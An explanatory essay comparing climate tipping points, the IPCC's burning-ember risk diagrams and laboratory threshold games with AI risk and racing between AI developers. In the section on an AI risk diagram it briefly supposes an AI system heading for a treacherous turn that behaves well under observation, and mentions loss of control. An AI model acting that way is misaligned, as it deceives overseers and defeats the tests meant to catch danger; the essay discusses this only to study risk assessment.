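*Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system* (Lenton, Held and colleagues, 2008) introduced the term "tipping element" for a large component of the Earth system that may pass a tipping point. Its shortlist of nine included the Greenland ice sheet, the Amazon rainforest and the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues, 2022) revised the list. It includes a part of the climate only if change in that part sustains itself beyond some level of warming and has significant, widespread effects.

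Feedback creates a threshold only if it is strong enough for a change to keep growing by itself, with each round at least as large as the last. The feedback in Arctic summer sea ice is too weak for this. As bright ice gives way to dark water, the sea absorbs more sunlight, which melts more ice, but the ice has still shrunk roughly in proportion to cumulative emissions. Armstrong McKay and colleagues therefore removed it from the list of climate tipping points and call its feedback "threshold-free".

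Deposits of frozen methane tip locally at different temperatures, so their combined effect stays roughly proportional to the warming, and they don't count as a tipping element. Coral reefs also die locally, but they count as a tipping element because heat can bleach reefs across 1,000 kilometres at about the same time. Frozen ground thaws gradually as the Arctic warms, but it could also slump abruptly over wide areas from about 1.5°C of global warming, and it might heat itself from within and collapse at about 4°C.

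### How researchers estimate a threshold

As the surface of the Greenland ice sheet melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster. In three modelling studies, this feedback becomes self-sustaining at about 1.5°C, 1.6°C and 2.7°C above pre-industrial temperatures. Evidence from past climates suggests that the ice sheet probably collapsed during a long period more than 1.5°C warmer, and recent observations show signs of instability in the west. In another model, there was no threshold for total collapse, although some of the loss became irreversible beyond about 2°C to 2.5°C. From this evidence, Armstrong McKay and colleagues chose a best estimate of 1.5°C for the threshold, with a range of 0.8°C to 3°C.

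Greenland's ice sheet would take about 10,000 years to collapse, or at least 1,000 if warming went far past the threshold. Cooling back to 1.4°C would not be enough to restore the ice, because the past record suggests that ice fully covers Greenland only when warming is below about 0.5°C. But because the ice melts slowly, a few decades above the threshold might not commit it to collapse.

Threshold estimates can be badly wrong. In 2008, Lenton and colleagues' range for the West Antarctic ice sheet was equivalent to 3.5°C to 5.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures. The 2022 range is 1°C to 3°C. Much of this ice rests on ground below sea level, and where the ground slopes down inland, a retreating edge reaches thicker ice, loses it faster and retreats further. Later observations and models suggested that parts of the ice sheet might be close to the point where this retreat sustains itself,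 or past it. Anyone who had treated 3.5°C as a safe limit in 2008 would have allowed more warming than the top of the 2022 range.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues' best estimate is that the Atlantic circulation would tip at 4°C of warming, but they have low confidence in this and give a range of 1.4°C to 8°C. In one family of climate models, the circulation collapsed in a few runs between 1.4°C and 2.5°C and declined gradually in the rest. The models probably make the circulation too stable, and they leave out rapid meltwater from Greenland.

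Armstrong McKay and colleagues call tipping "possible" when warming is above the bottom of the estimated range for an element's threshold, and "likely" when it is above the best estimate. This table shows how many of their 16 elements have reached each point.

| Global warming | Bottom of range reached | Best estimate reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1°C | 5 | 0 |
| 1.5°C | 10 | 4 |
| 2°C | 13 | 7 |
| 3°C | 14 | 9 |
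| 4°C | 14 | 14 |
| 5°C | 16 | 14 |

The best estimates of the tipping thresholds are clustered, with seven between 1.5°C and 2°C and five between 3.5°C and 4°C. But the ranges around these estimates are so wide that the chance of crossing at least one threshold rises fairly smoothly with warming. This is why the Earth Commission's *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming* (2022) can describe a study of thresholds and also warn that risks increase with each tenth of a degree. Counting the thresholds crossed is only a crude measure of danger, because it gives winter ice in the Barents Sea the same weight as the East Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough water to raise sea level by about 50 metres.

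### When one collapse affects another

Tipping elements can affect each other directly. According to Grist, fresh water from Greenland's melting ice could disrupt the Atlantic circulation, which could in turn shift the Amazon's wet and dry seasons. They can also interact by changing the global temperature. A collapse of frozen ground would warm the world by about 0.2°C to 0.4°C over several decades, which could push another element past its threshold. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation would cool the world by about 0.5°C on average, which might keep some other elements from tipping.

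Armstrong McKay and colleagues say that the strength of these interactions and the direction of some are uncertain, but that together they tend to lower the thresholds. Their estimates treat each element separately and so probably understate the danger. Interactions between AI dangers are even less certain. Climate scientists at least know which physical links to measure, such as flows of heat, salt and fresh water.

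### Whether the term "tipping point" helps

Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, accept that an ice-sheet collapse or a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation would be gravely concerning. They object to using one label for such different things. Ice-sheet loss is irreversible and feeds on itself, but isn't abrupt on a human timescale. Summer sea-ice loss seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying, yet reviews of tipping points often include it. Other researchers have applied the term "tipping point" to electric cars and food waste.

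They also argue that even the standard examples may not have a single threshold. In at least some climate models, the Atlantic circulation collapses in some runs but not in others, although greenhouse gases follow the same path in all of them. If collapse began at a fixed temperature, these runs should all end the same way.

This uncertainty differs from not knowing where a threshold lies. Suppose the circulation collapses in 10% of runs at 2°C, 30% at 3°C and 60% at 4°C. More research could make those percentages more accurate, but the risk would still rise gradually with temperature, because outcomes vary between runs at the same temperature. AI risk may behave similarly, since success in Zhao and colleagues' small models depended partly on the random seed.

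Another complaint is that people confuse policy targets with physical thresholds. Interviews and surveys suggest this confusion was common among participants in the 2017 climate negotiations, and phrases such as "the 1.5°C tipping point" encourage it. Kopp and colleagues fear it could lead people to support drastic attempts to cool the planet just to stay below an arbitrary line, or to give up once the world crosses it. Scientists may also lose credibility if no obvious catastrophe follows. AI developers could lose credibility in the same way if they announced that a model had crossed a danger threshold and nothing happened.

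The idea of a tipping point may do little to spur action. Kopp and colleagues cite an experiment that gave one group a description of steady climate change, a second group a description with tipping points, and a third group no information. The two descriptions produced no significant difference in how controllable people thought climate change was. Kopp and colleagues expect floods and heatwaves to do more to change policy, because people can see them happening.

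Armstrong McKay and colleagues' definition answers part of this criticism. They explain how each change sustains itself, estimate how long it would take and state their confidence, and they had already removed summer sea ice from their list. Four of their best estimates are exactly 1.5°C, but the ranges around those four run from 0.8°C to 3°C, so a defender of the 1.5°C target can't use them to show that anything special happens there. A careful definition also doesn't deal with runs that start the same and end differently.

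Kopp and colleagues would prefer researchers to say separately whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying. This would help in arguments about AI, where people often say "threshold" when they mean only one of these. For example, a treacherous turn would be abrupt, while gradual disempowerment could be irreversible without being abrupt.

### How a burning-ember diagram works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, first published the diagram in 2001. *Burning Embers*, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, reviews how the IPCC has made it since then. The diagram has a bar for each of five "reasons for concern": damage to unique systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the unequal distribution of harm, total worldwide damage, and large-scale singular events such as the collapse of an ice sheet. In the modern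 version, the bars stand side by side, with temperature on the vertical axis.

White means scientists can't detect any harm that they can attribute to climate change. Yellow means moderate risk, where they can detect harm and attribute it to climate change with at least medium confidence. Red means a high risk of severe and widespread harm. The IPCC later added purple for very high risk, including irreversible damage and harm beyond people's ability to adapt. The original diagram has no green because green might suggest safety.

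The colours blend because nobody knows exactly where one level of risk gives way to the next. The same blend can therefore represent harm that increases gradually or a sudden collapse at an unknown temperature. The bar for singular events looks as smooth as the others even though it covers the tipping elements. It shows that the experts expect more danger at 3°C than at 2°C, but not whether the danger would jump somewhere in between.

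Experts place the transitions by judgement. At first, the experts writing a chapter discussed the literature until they agreed, and didn't document how they reached agreement. For a 2019 report on land, eight experts followed a stricter procedure. They built a database from more than 300 articles and agreed on what each level of risk meant. Each expert then gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for every transition, with reasons. They saw each other's answers without names, revised their own, and then met with a facilitator to reach a consensus.

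For the bar on food supply stability, the second round narrowed the experts' estimates for two of the three transitions but barely changed those for the third. The experts also had to choose between precision and confidence. They might have high confidence that a transition lies between 1°C and 3°C, but low confidence that it lies between 1.8°C and 2.2°C. Readers can tell which kind of estimate they are looking at if the confidence level is stated next to the bar.

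A 2019 report on oceans and ice added a way to show the effect of precautions. It scored the risk from rising seas for four kinds of coastal place, including large cities and low-lying islands. It showed the risk once with modest protective measures and once with the most ambitious ones, such as better sea defences and moving people away from the coast.

### Why the colours moved down

The experts have generally placed the same level of risk at a lower temperature with each new assessment. Zommers and colleagues cite a comparison in which the average midpoint between moderate and high risk fell from 2.85°C in the 2001 report to 1.5°C in judgements based on the next assessment. For large-scale singular events, the change to high risk fell from about 5.5°C in 2001 to below 2°C in 2018, partly because of new evidence about ice sheet melt in past warm periods.

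Not every transition moved down. The experts later placed risks from extreme weather at slightly higher temperatures, perhaps because they had started to require evidence that climate change was the cause. The group of experts also changed, and only two of the 19 people who wrote one assessment's chapter had worked on the previous one. Zommers and colleagues think new research explains most of the changes, but say scientists need to check that changes in method or author bias aren't responsible.

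A run of revisions in one direction suggests that the early diagrams understated the risk. If the experts' first estimates had been equally likely to be too high or too low, later research should have raised about as many as it lowered. This may be because white means "undetectable", so a danger that nobody has studied looks the same as one that doesn't exist. A first diagram of AI risk could easily understate risk in the same way.

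Zommers and colleagues recommend that the IPCC use one standard procedure that combines anonymous judgements with group discussion, run by an independent moderator who is neither an author nor one of the experts. They also want the IPCC to publish the procedure in advance, release the data behind each transition, and use the same definitions of risk in every report. That would make it easier to tell whether a colour transition moved because of new evidence or a new method.

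### What an AI version would need

An AI version of the IPCC's burning embers diagram would need a set of risks, an axis for each, evidence for each transition between risk levels, and a way to show safeguards. The bars could cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and gradual disempowerment. They could use different axes. The IPCC has plotted embers against sea level and carbon dioxide as well as temperature, and gradual disempowerment might be better plotted against the share of important work that AI does than against capability.

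For cyberattacks, for example, the bar's axis could be the longest attack that a widely available model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Moderate risk could mean that investigators can attribute serious losses to AI. High risk could mean repeated shutdowns of essential services across whole countries, and very high risk could mean damage so widespread that those countries can't restore the services for years. The values in the table are invented to illustrate the layout.

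| Length of attack | Risk with weak defences | Risk with strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| 5 hours | Moderate | Undetectable |
| 20 hours | Moderate to high | Moderate |
| 100 hours | High | Moderate |
| 500 hours | High to very high | Moderate to high |
| 2,000 hours | Very high | High |

The evidence would get weaker further down the table. Experts could use records of real attacks to judge the change to moderate risk, but would have to rely on simulated networks, preferably with live defenders, for the change to high risk. They would have little except argument for very high risk, and should state low confidence. Climate scientists can study what happened to ice sheets when the Earth was last at least this warm, but AI researchers have no earlier period of more capable systems to study.

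An AI risk diagram could show weak and strong defences separately, as in the report on oceans and ice, so that capability doesn't appear to be the only cause of danger. The IPCC treats risk as a combination of a hazard (such as a flood), the people and property exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. For a cyberattack, these would be what the model can do, which systems it can reach and how well those systems resist it. All three can change within months. *Understanding the dynamic nature of risk in climate change assessments* (Viner, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) criticises the IPCC's framework for its limited ability to reflect such changes. An AI diagram would need a date and frequent updates.

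An AI risk diagram would also have to show disagreement between experts. Suppose five experts think the risk of losing control becomes very high at 160 on a capability index, and five others think this happens at 260. The average is 210, which none of them believes. Climate experts can often narrow such gaps by examining the same studies, but people who disagree about a treacherous turn have few studies that could settle it. Two separate marks would show their disagreement more accurately than one wide band of blended colour.

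### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike temperature, capability is not a single physical quantity. A degree of warming has much the same effect on an ice sheet whether the carbon dioxide came from coal or gas, but two AI models with the same index score can pose different dangers. Giving every bar its own axis would reduce this problem. However, the climate diagram is so useful because a reader can draw a line across it at 2°C and see every risk at that temperature, and separate axes would remove that advantage.

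AI capability can also rise faster than global temperature. Temperature can't rise by two degrees in a month, so the world would pass through yellow and red before it reached purple, but a single AI release might skip a colour. The climate diagram doesn't show the rate of warming, although Zommers and colleagues note that slower warming gives people more time to adapt. An AI version would need to show the speed of change. Marking the date when models reached each level would at least show how long people had between one colour and the next.

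White would be the most problematic colour in an AI risk diagram. An ice sheet melts in the same way whether or not scientists are measuring it, but an AI system heading for a treacherous turn might behave well under observation, so the bar for loss of control could stay white until the catastrophe. Kopp and colleagues ask climate scientists to distinguish outcomes they know to be unlikely from outcomes whose likelihood they don't know. An AI diagram could do the same by using white only where tests or experience give good reason to think the risk is low, and grey where nobody knows. On today's evidence, much of the bar for loss of control would be grey.

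## When a threshold makes cooperation self-enforcing

A sharp threshold at a known location can turn a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, because a party that cheats suffers the catastrophe too. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) worked out when fear of the catastrophe is enough to sustain a treaty. He wrote about countries and greenhouse gases, but noted that similar thresholds exist for orbital debris, antibiotic resistance and overfishing.

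### Why cheating doesn't pay at a known threshold

Barrett gives an example with 20 countries. Each unit of emissions a country cuts is worth 1 to each of the 20, because it slows gradual warming. Each additional unit is harder to cut, so cutting q units costs a country q²/2. If the countries together cut at least 600 units, they avoid a catastrophe that would cost each of them X.

Suppose 19 countries each cut their share of 30 units. The last country could do the same, or it could cut only 1 unit, as it would if there were no catastrophe to avoid. Cutting 1 unit instead of 30 saves it 449.5 in costs but adds 29 in damage from gradual warming, a net gain of 420.5. But the total cut then falls from 600 to 571, so the country also suffers the catastrophe and loses X. If X is above 420.5, the country does better by cutting 30, and the treaty needs no inspectors or penalties.

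This result has two limits. First, if the other countries each cut only 1 unit, it isn't worthwhile for the last one to make up the difference alone, so it also cuts 1. Mutual recklessness is therefore stable too, and a treaty helps by leading everyone to expect restraint. Second, the loss X must be large. The 20 countries as a group do better to avoid the catastrophe whenever X is above 50, but when X is between 50 and 420.5, each country still gains by cheating. In that range, they face a prisoners' dilemma even if they know the threshold exactly.

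Barrett uses the same reasoning to explain an experiment that Manfred Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. Six students each received €40. In each of ten rounds they could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, without communicating. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, each had a 90% chance of losing it all. Each student would keep €20 if all six paid €2 every round, but only €4 on average if nobody paid. Yet only five of the ten groups reached €120.

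Barrett thinks the students failed mainly because they couldn't talk to each other, and he shows that an agreement between them would have held. If one student withdrew, the other five could pay a total of €84 and leave the sixth to pay the remaining €36. The sixth would be willing to pay, because the €4 left over is as much as they could expect to keep if the fund fell short. Withdrawing would therefore leave that student with €4 instead of €20.

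### How wide the uncertainty can be

Nobody knows exactly where such a threshold lies. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) calculates how uncertain the threshold can be before cooperation breaks down. In its game, ten players each decide how many poker chips to contribute towards avoiding a shared loss. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Each chip contributed pays every player €0.05, which represents the benefit of limiting gradual warming. If the group's total falls short of the threshold, every player loses €15.

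Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between Qmin and Qmax. Once the group's total is inside this range, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1/(Qmax − Qmin). If b is the €0.05 benefit, X is the €15 loss and c_B is the €1 cost of an expensive chip, buying one more is worthwhile for a player if

b + X/(Qmax − Qmin) ≥ c_B.

Rearranging gives the widest range at which cooperation can sustain itself:

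Qmax − Qmin ≤ X/(c_B − b) = 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips.

If the range is narrower than this and the others contribute their full shares, each player does best to do the same. The group then reaches Qmax and eliminates the risk. Contributing nothing is also stable if nobody expects the others to contribute, so this is a coordination game.

If the range is wider than 15.8 chips, each player does best to contribute no expensive chips, whatever the others do. Without them the group can contribute at most 100 chips, which is too few to lower the risk in any version of the game. The cheap chips then aren't worth contributing either, because each costs €0.10 and returns only €0.05 to the player who contributes it.

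For the group, though, an expensive chip is worth twice its €1 cost if the threshold lies between 100 and 200. Each player gains €0.15 in reduced risk plus the €0.05 benefit, which adds up to €2 across the group. The player who pays for the chip receives only €0.20 of that, so the game is a prisoners' dilemma.

Barrett's 20 countries face the same problem. If the threshold lies between 550 and 650 units instead of exactly at 600, each country must contribute 32.5 units to remove all the risk. The last unit costs a country 32.5, brings it a benefit of 1 and lowers the risk by one percentage point. A country therefore gains from contributing its full share only if the catastrophe would cost it at least 3,150, more than seven times the loss required when the threshold is known. (Barrett's table gives 9,923, but his payoff formula implies 3,150.) For the group as a whole, the loss that justifies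 removing the risk rises only from 50 to 78.

These results depend on the threshold lying somewhere in a range with definite ends. If its location instead follows a bell curve, each further unit of restraint is less and less likely to be the one that prevents catastrophe, so countries stop before they have removed all the risk. Barrett considers full coordination possible in his uniform case but not with most other distributions. He finds that it makes little difference whether the curve has thin or fat tails. Uncertainty about the size of the loss makes no difference if countries care only about the average loss.

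### An unknown step and a smooth slope

When players don't know where a threshold is, their expected risk changes smoothly, so they have the same incentive as if the risk really were smooth. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, the odds at every total are the same as for a risk that falls by one percentage point per chip over that range. A player who cares only about money therefore has no reason to play the two games differently.

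In both cases, each chip inside the range is worth X divided by the width of the range. Restraint pays if that value exceeds its private cost, which is €0.95 after subtracting the €0.05 benefit. It therefore pays when the range is 10 chips wide and each chip is worth €1.50, but not when the range is 20 chips wide and each is worth €0.75.

A smooth risk can therefore sustain cooperation if it is steep enough. If the danger fell smoothly from 100% at 145 chips to zero at 155, each chip would be worth €1.50 to the player who bought it, and an agreement could hold without a sharp threshold. But if people know only that a sharp threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, they have no more reason to cooperate than if the risk changed gradually. Cooperation depends less on whether the risk jumps than on how precisely people can locate the rise.

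The equivalence holds only when the parties decide once. If they act in stages, Liski and Salanié's distinction between an unknown threshold and a standing risk matters again.

If risk fell steadily across every possible level of restraint, cooperating would also require no trust in others. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models groups of eight in which the threshold is a number of contributors, equally likely to be anything from zero to eight. Each person's contribution then has a 1 in 9 chance of being decisive, however many others contribute. If a group that misses the threshold has a 90% chance of losing everything, contributing lowers each person's chance of loss by 10 percentage points. Contributing is therefore worthwhile whatever the others do, as long as it costs less than 10% of that person's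 wealth.

### Forty groups and a spinning wheel

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in 40 groups of ten. Each group played the poker-chip game under one of four sets of rules. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15. Others knew the threshold but only that the loss lay between €10 and €20. Other groups knew the loss but only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, and the rest knew only the ranges for both. A computerised spinning wheel picked the unknown numbers after everyone had chosen. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

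Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. In each of the two failures, one student gave far less than they had pledged. Knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four had at most a 20% chance, and all four lost when the wheel was spun.

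When the loss was fixed at €15, students who didn't know the threshold proposed an average target of 166 chips but contributed 77, while students who knew it proposed 152 and contributed 151. Barrett and Dannenberg think this explains why countries could agree to limit warming to 2°C and then pledge cuts too small to achieve it.

### Testing the dividing line

The 2012 experiment compared a known threshold with a highly uncertain one. In their 2014 study of the dividing line, Barrett and Dannenberg added three ranges in between, bringing the total to 500 students in 50 groups. The loss was always €15, and the average threshold was always 150 chips. The dividing line, at 15.8 chips, falls between the ranges of 10 and 20.

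| Threshold | Value of one more chip in reduced risk | Total needed for safety | Average total | Outcome for the ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 for the chip that reaches 150 | 150 | 150.9 | 8 safe |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 155 | 153.5 | 4 safe, 6 with a 30% to 80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 160 | 117.4 | None with any chance |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 165 | 112.9 | None with any chance |
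| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 200 | 77.2 | 1 with a 7% chance |

Success disappeared between the second row and the third, as the theory implies. The groups facing 145 to 155 did well even though they had no simple rule to follow. Splitting 155 equally among ten people would take 15.5 chips each, but they could give only whole chips, so some had to give 16 while others gave 15.

Students also kept their pledges less often as the threshold became more uncertain. When the threshold was exactly 150, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged. This share fell to 80% with a range of 10, 55% with a range of 20, and 18% with a range of 100. Students who had a reason to keep their pledges mostly did, and the others could see this and trusted them.

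Contributions changed less sharply than outcomes. According to the model, players should contribute nothing once the range exceeds 15.8 chips, but groups with a range of 20 contributed 117 chips on average, only about a quarter less than groups with a range of 10. The best group with a range of 20 contributed 139, one chip short of the point where the risk would begin to fall. Contributions then declined gradually as the range widened further. The experiment also can't confirm the cutoff of 15.8, because any cutoff between 10 and 20 would fit the results.

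Earlier experiments found weaker effects from uncertainty about the threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg list 12 studies, most with groups of five and none with communication. Cooperation generally fell only when uncertainty increased by a large amount, and in one study greater uncertainty raised contributions when the average threshold was low. Those studies weren't designed around a dividing line, so they don't contradict it, but they suggest that a clear break depends on the design of the game.

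### Adding a danger without making it precise

An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had another 100 students play the poker-chip game without a catastrophe, so their only reason to contribute was the €0.05 that each chip paid to everyone. They compared these students with the 2012 groups that faced a loss of €15.

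Groups contributed 49 chips on average when there was no catastrophe, 77 when the threshold was uncertain but between 100 and 200, and 151 when it was exactly 150. In theory, selfish players would contribute nothing in the first two games. Barrett and Dannenberg expected players to contribute more with the uncertain threshold than with no catastrophe because they had more to lose by failing to cooperate. Full cooperation would have left each player €14 better off than no cooperation with the uncertain threshold, compared with €4 without a catastrophe.

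Fear of a catastrophe therefore increased contributions by more than half, but hardly any of the extra effort reduced the danger. Nine of the ten groups with an uncertain threshold were certain to suffer the loss. Many students compromised by contributing only their ten cheap chips, which Barrett and Dannenberg compare to the modest emission cuts that countries made under the Kyoto Protocol.

This comparison doesn't test whether people respond differently to a sharp threshold than to a gradual change in risk. The game without a threshold removed the €15 loss altogether, so the rise from 49 to 77 chips is the effect of adding a danger, not of making it sharp. A direct test, which none of these experiments included, would keep the €15 loss and tell some groups that a hidden threshold lies between 100 and 200 chips, and others that the risk falls by one percentage point per chip over the same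 range. The odds would be identical, so any difference in contributions would come from how people think about thresholds.

### When nobody knows the odds

The students in these games knew that every number in the range was equally likely. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) tested what happens when people don't know how likely each number is, in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*. They put 180 students into groups of six and used rules close to those of Milinski and colleagues, with €40 each and ten rounds of payments. A group that failed lost 90% of its remaining money. Unlike the students in 2008, these students could propose a group target before the first and sixth rounds.

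A third of the groups knew they had to reach €120. Another third knew the threshold was one of 13 amounts between €0 and €240, all equally likely. For the rest, the experimenters sent one student to another room to distribute 52 balls among the 13 amounts however he or she liked. At the end of the session, a volunteer drew one ball to set the threshold. Until then, neither the players nor the experimenters knew how likely each amount was.

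Every group that knew the threshold reached it. Only half of Milinski's groups had reached the same target, which fits Barrett's view that communication matters, although ten groups on each side of the comparison is a small sample. Uncertainty about the threshold made contributions more erratic and success less common, especially when players didn't know the odds. Groups coped better when members made early and credible commitments.

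Even with perfect cooperation, groups with an uncertain threshold could have guaranteed success only by contributing €240, all the money they had, which would have left them nothing to protect. With known odds, the best total was €100, which gave a 46% chance of success. A wide range of possible thresholds can therefore make complete safety too expensive even for people who cooperate, as well as tempting people to cheat.

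### Better information about the threshold

Better science might restore cooperation by reducing uncertainty about the threshold. Climate researchers look for early-warning signals, such as a system taking longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. The dividing line implies that such signals have to be very precise. In the experiment, narrowing the threshold's range from 100 chips to 20 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty and raised contributions from 77 to 117 chips, but it didn't make any group safe. Narrowing it from 20 to 10 removed far less uncertainty but made nearly all the difference to whether groups were safe.

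Hurlstone and colleagues tested warning signals in a similar game. A signal that narrowed the uncertainty to within 10% of the threshold improved cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. One that narrowed it only to within 30% did not help. Barrett adds that a signal can miss a real threshold or point to one that doesn't exist. A signal also appears only as the threshold gets close, when stopping quickly is expensive. The more restraint costs, the smaller the uncertainty must be for cooperation to survive. In the poker-chip game, raising the price of the expensive chips from €1 to €2 would cut the widest range of uncertainty that cooperation could survive from 15.8 chips to 7.7.

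Someone also has to pay to find out where the threshold is. In the model of Fernández Domingos and colleagues, simulated people can buy exact knowledge of the threshold before deciding whether to contribute, and they tend to copy those who do well. When contributing cost 10% of a person's wealth and information cost 1%, the option to buy information made groups more successful at almost every level of risk. When information cost as much as contributing, the option generally made groups less successful.

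Information is never worth more to a single buyer than the cost of contributing. Someone who would contribute anyway can use it only to avoid pointless contributions, which saves at most that cost. Someone who wouldn't contribute expects the loss from a wasted contribution to outweigh the gain from a useful one, so learning when to contribute is worth less than the waste it avoids.

The benefit to the group can be much larger. When buyers shared what they learned, cooperation became established at lower levels of risk, because one informed person could guide the whole group. But each person would prefer somebody else to pay, because buyers earned less than those who relied on them when the risk was too low for cooperation to become established. That is a reason to fund such research jointly, though the simulated buyers used information crudely. They compared the threshold with a fixed number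 without considering whether their own contribution was likely to matter.

When messages passed through a network, random errors hardly reduced success, but success fell when some sources always reported a threshold of zero, meaning that no effort was necessary. These sources did the most harm when they had many connections, and success recovered once they were gone.

There is some experimental evidence that buying information helps. Fernández Domingos and colleagues report that Xu and Stangenberg (2025) let players pay to learn privately exactly where an uncertain threshold lay. Groups succeeded more often when they had this option, and more often still when players could see who had bought the information.

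### Penalties can make up the difference

Parties can also change the payoffs. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, members restrict trade with countries that stay out. If losing that trade costs a country more than it would gain by free riding, it will want to join as long as it expects the others to. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement over relying only on the fear of a threshold.

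The poker-chip game shows how a penalty and better knowledge of the threshold could work together. An expensive chip costs €1. With a range of 100 chips, it is worth €0.20 to the player who buys it, so a fine of €0.80 for each missing chip would make contributing worthwhile. With a range of 20 chips, it is worth €0.80, so a fine of €0.20 would be enough. Better knowledge of the threshold can therefore help even when it isn't precise enough to sustain cooperation alone, because a smaller fine will work. Somebody still has to measure what each party contributes and collect the fine.

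### What groups of students can show

These experiments are good evidence that the width of the range affects how people cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg randomly assigned students to the versions and held the loss and the average threshold constant across the five ranges. The students passed test questions on the rules and practised five times with different groups. Most said they disliked risk, but the more cautious ones didn't play differently, so attitudes to risk probably don't explain the results.

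All three papers use the same 20 groups for the threshold of exactly 150 and the range from 100 to 200, so their results for those two versions count as one finding. Together the papers cover 800 different students, not 1,200, and each version has only ten groups.

The stakes were also tiny. A student could lose €15, but also received €20 that couldn't be spent in the game, so nobody left with less money than they came with. Larger stakes would not necessarily change the result, because the dividing line depends only on the ratio of the loss to the costs. It would stay at 15.8 chips if the loss and all the costs were a million times larger. But we can't infer from a €15 loss how people would weigh a loss they could never recover from, or how a government would act when its leaders bear the costs and their successors get the benefits.

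The experiment also lacked many of the difficulties of real agreements. All the players had the same costs and the same amount to lose, moved at the same time, and saw everyone's exact contribution afterwards. They played for real only once, so they couldn't build a reputation or punish cheats later. Either might have helped the groups with wide ranges.

Above all, the experimenters had announced the range for the threshold, so everyone believed the same one. Suppose instead that five players were convinced the threshold was between 145 and 155, and the other five thought it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. An expensive chip would be worth €0.20 to the doubters, so they would refuse to buy any of the expensive ones. Even if the convinced players contributed all their chips and the doubters all their cheap ones, the group would have 150 chips, five short of the 155 the convinced players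 thought necessary for safety.

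## Which of these games AI development resembles

The players in the laboratory games paid to avoid a loss. AI developers face a similar choice, except that each would hold back by giving up some of the profit from moving ahead. Whether they can hold back together depends on how much danger the next step adds and how much profit it brings.

Suppose two developers have equally capable systems. If one adds a unit of capability and the other adds none, the first gains 3, of which 2.5 comes from customers it takes from its rival. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe depends on the more capable system, so it is the same whether one developer adds a unit or both do. The table shows one developer's expected payoff in each case.

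| Risk added by one unit | Both stop | It advances alone | Both advance | Only its rival advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 | 2.8 | 0.3 | −2.7 |
| 1% | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| 10% | 0 | −7 | −9.5 | −12.5 |

At a 0.2% risk, both developers are better off if both advance. At 1%, each does better to advance whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that both stopped, so this is a prisoners' dilemma. At 10%, each does best to copy its rival, which makes it a coordination game. The prisoners' dilemma becomes a coordination game at 3%, where the expected loss equals the gain from advancing alone.

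*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two company heads on this choice. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Players in a prisoners' dilemma would also prefer that everyone stopped, so Amodei's answer fits either game. Hassabis's answer is better evidence of a coordination game, because it is about what he would do if he knew his rivals would stop, though it doesn't commit him to pausing.

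### Four shapes of risk

If both developers know that catastrophe is certain at 150 on the capability index and that there is no risk below it, neither gains by reaching 150 as long as the other stops short. They have no reason to stop any earlier, so they would race to just below 150 and stay there. They could still both reach 150 if each expected the other to.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe harms all players equally, so the harm cancels out of the condition that determines when they race, and a higher risk doesn't deter them. The last two columns of the table above show a similar cancellation, since a developer whose rival advances does 3 better by advancing too, however great the danger. The argument for restraint depends on the columns where the rival stops, because a developer can prevent the catastrophe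 by stopping only if its rival stops too.

A step known to lie within a narrow range gives nearly the same result. If it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 145 and 155, each unit in that range adds ten percentage points of risk, and the developers can agree to stop at 145. With these numbers, Barrett's dividing line is a range of about 33 units. In any narrower range, each unit adds more than three points, and the developers can still agree to stop at the lower end.

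If the step could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, the first unit past 100 adds only one percentage point of risk, and two developers who decide one unit at a time will both continue. If they survive to 167, the next unit carries a 3% risk, and they could then agree to stop. But by that point they would already have run a two-in-three risk of catastrophe.

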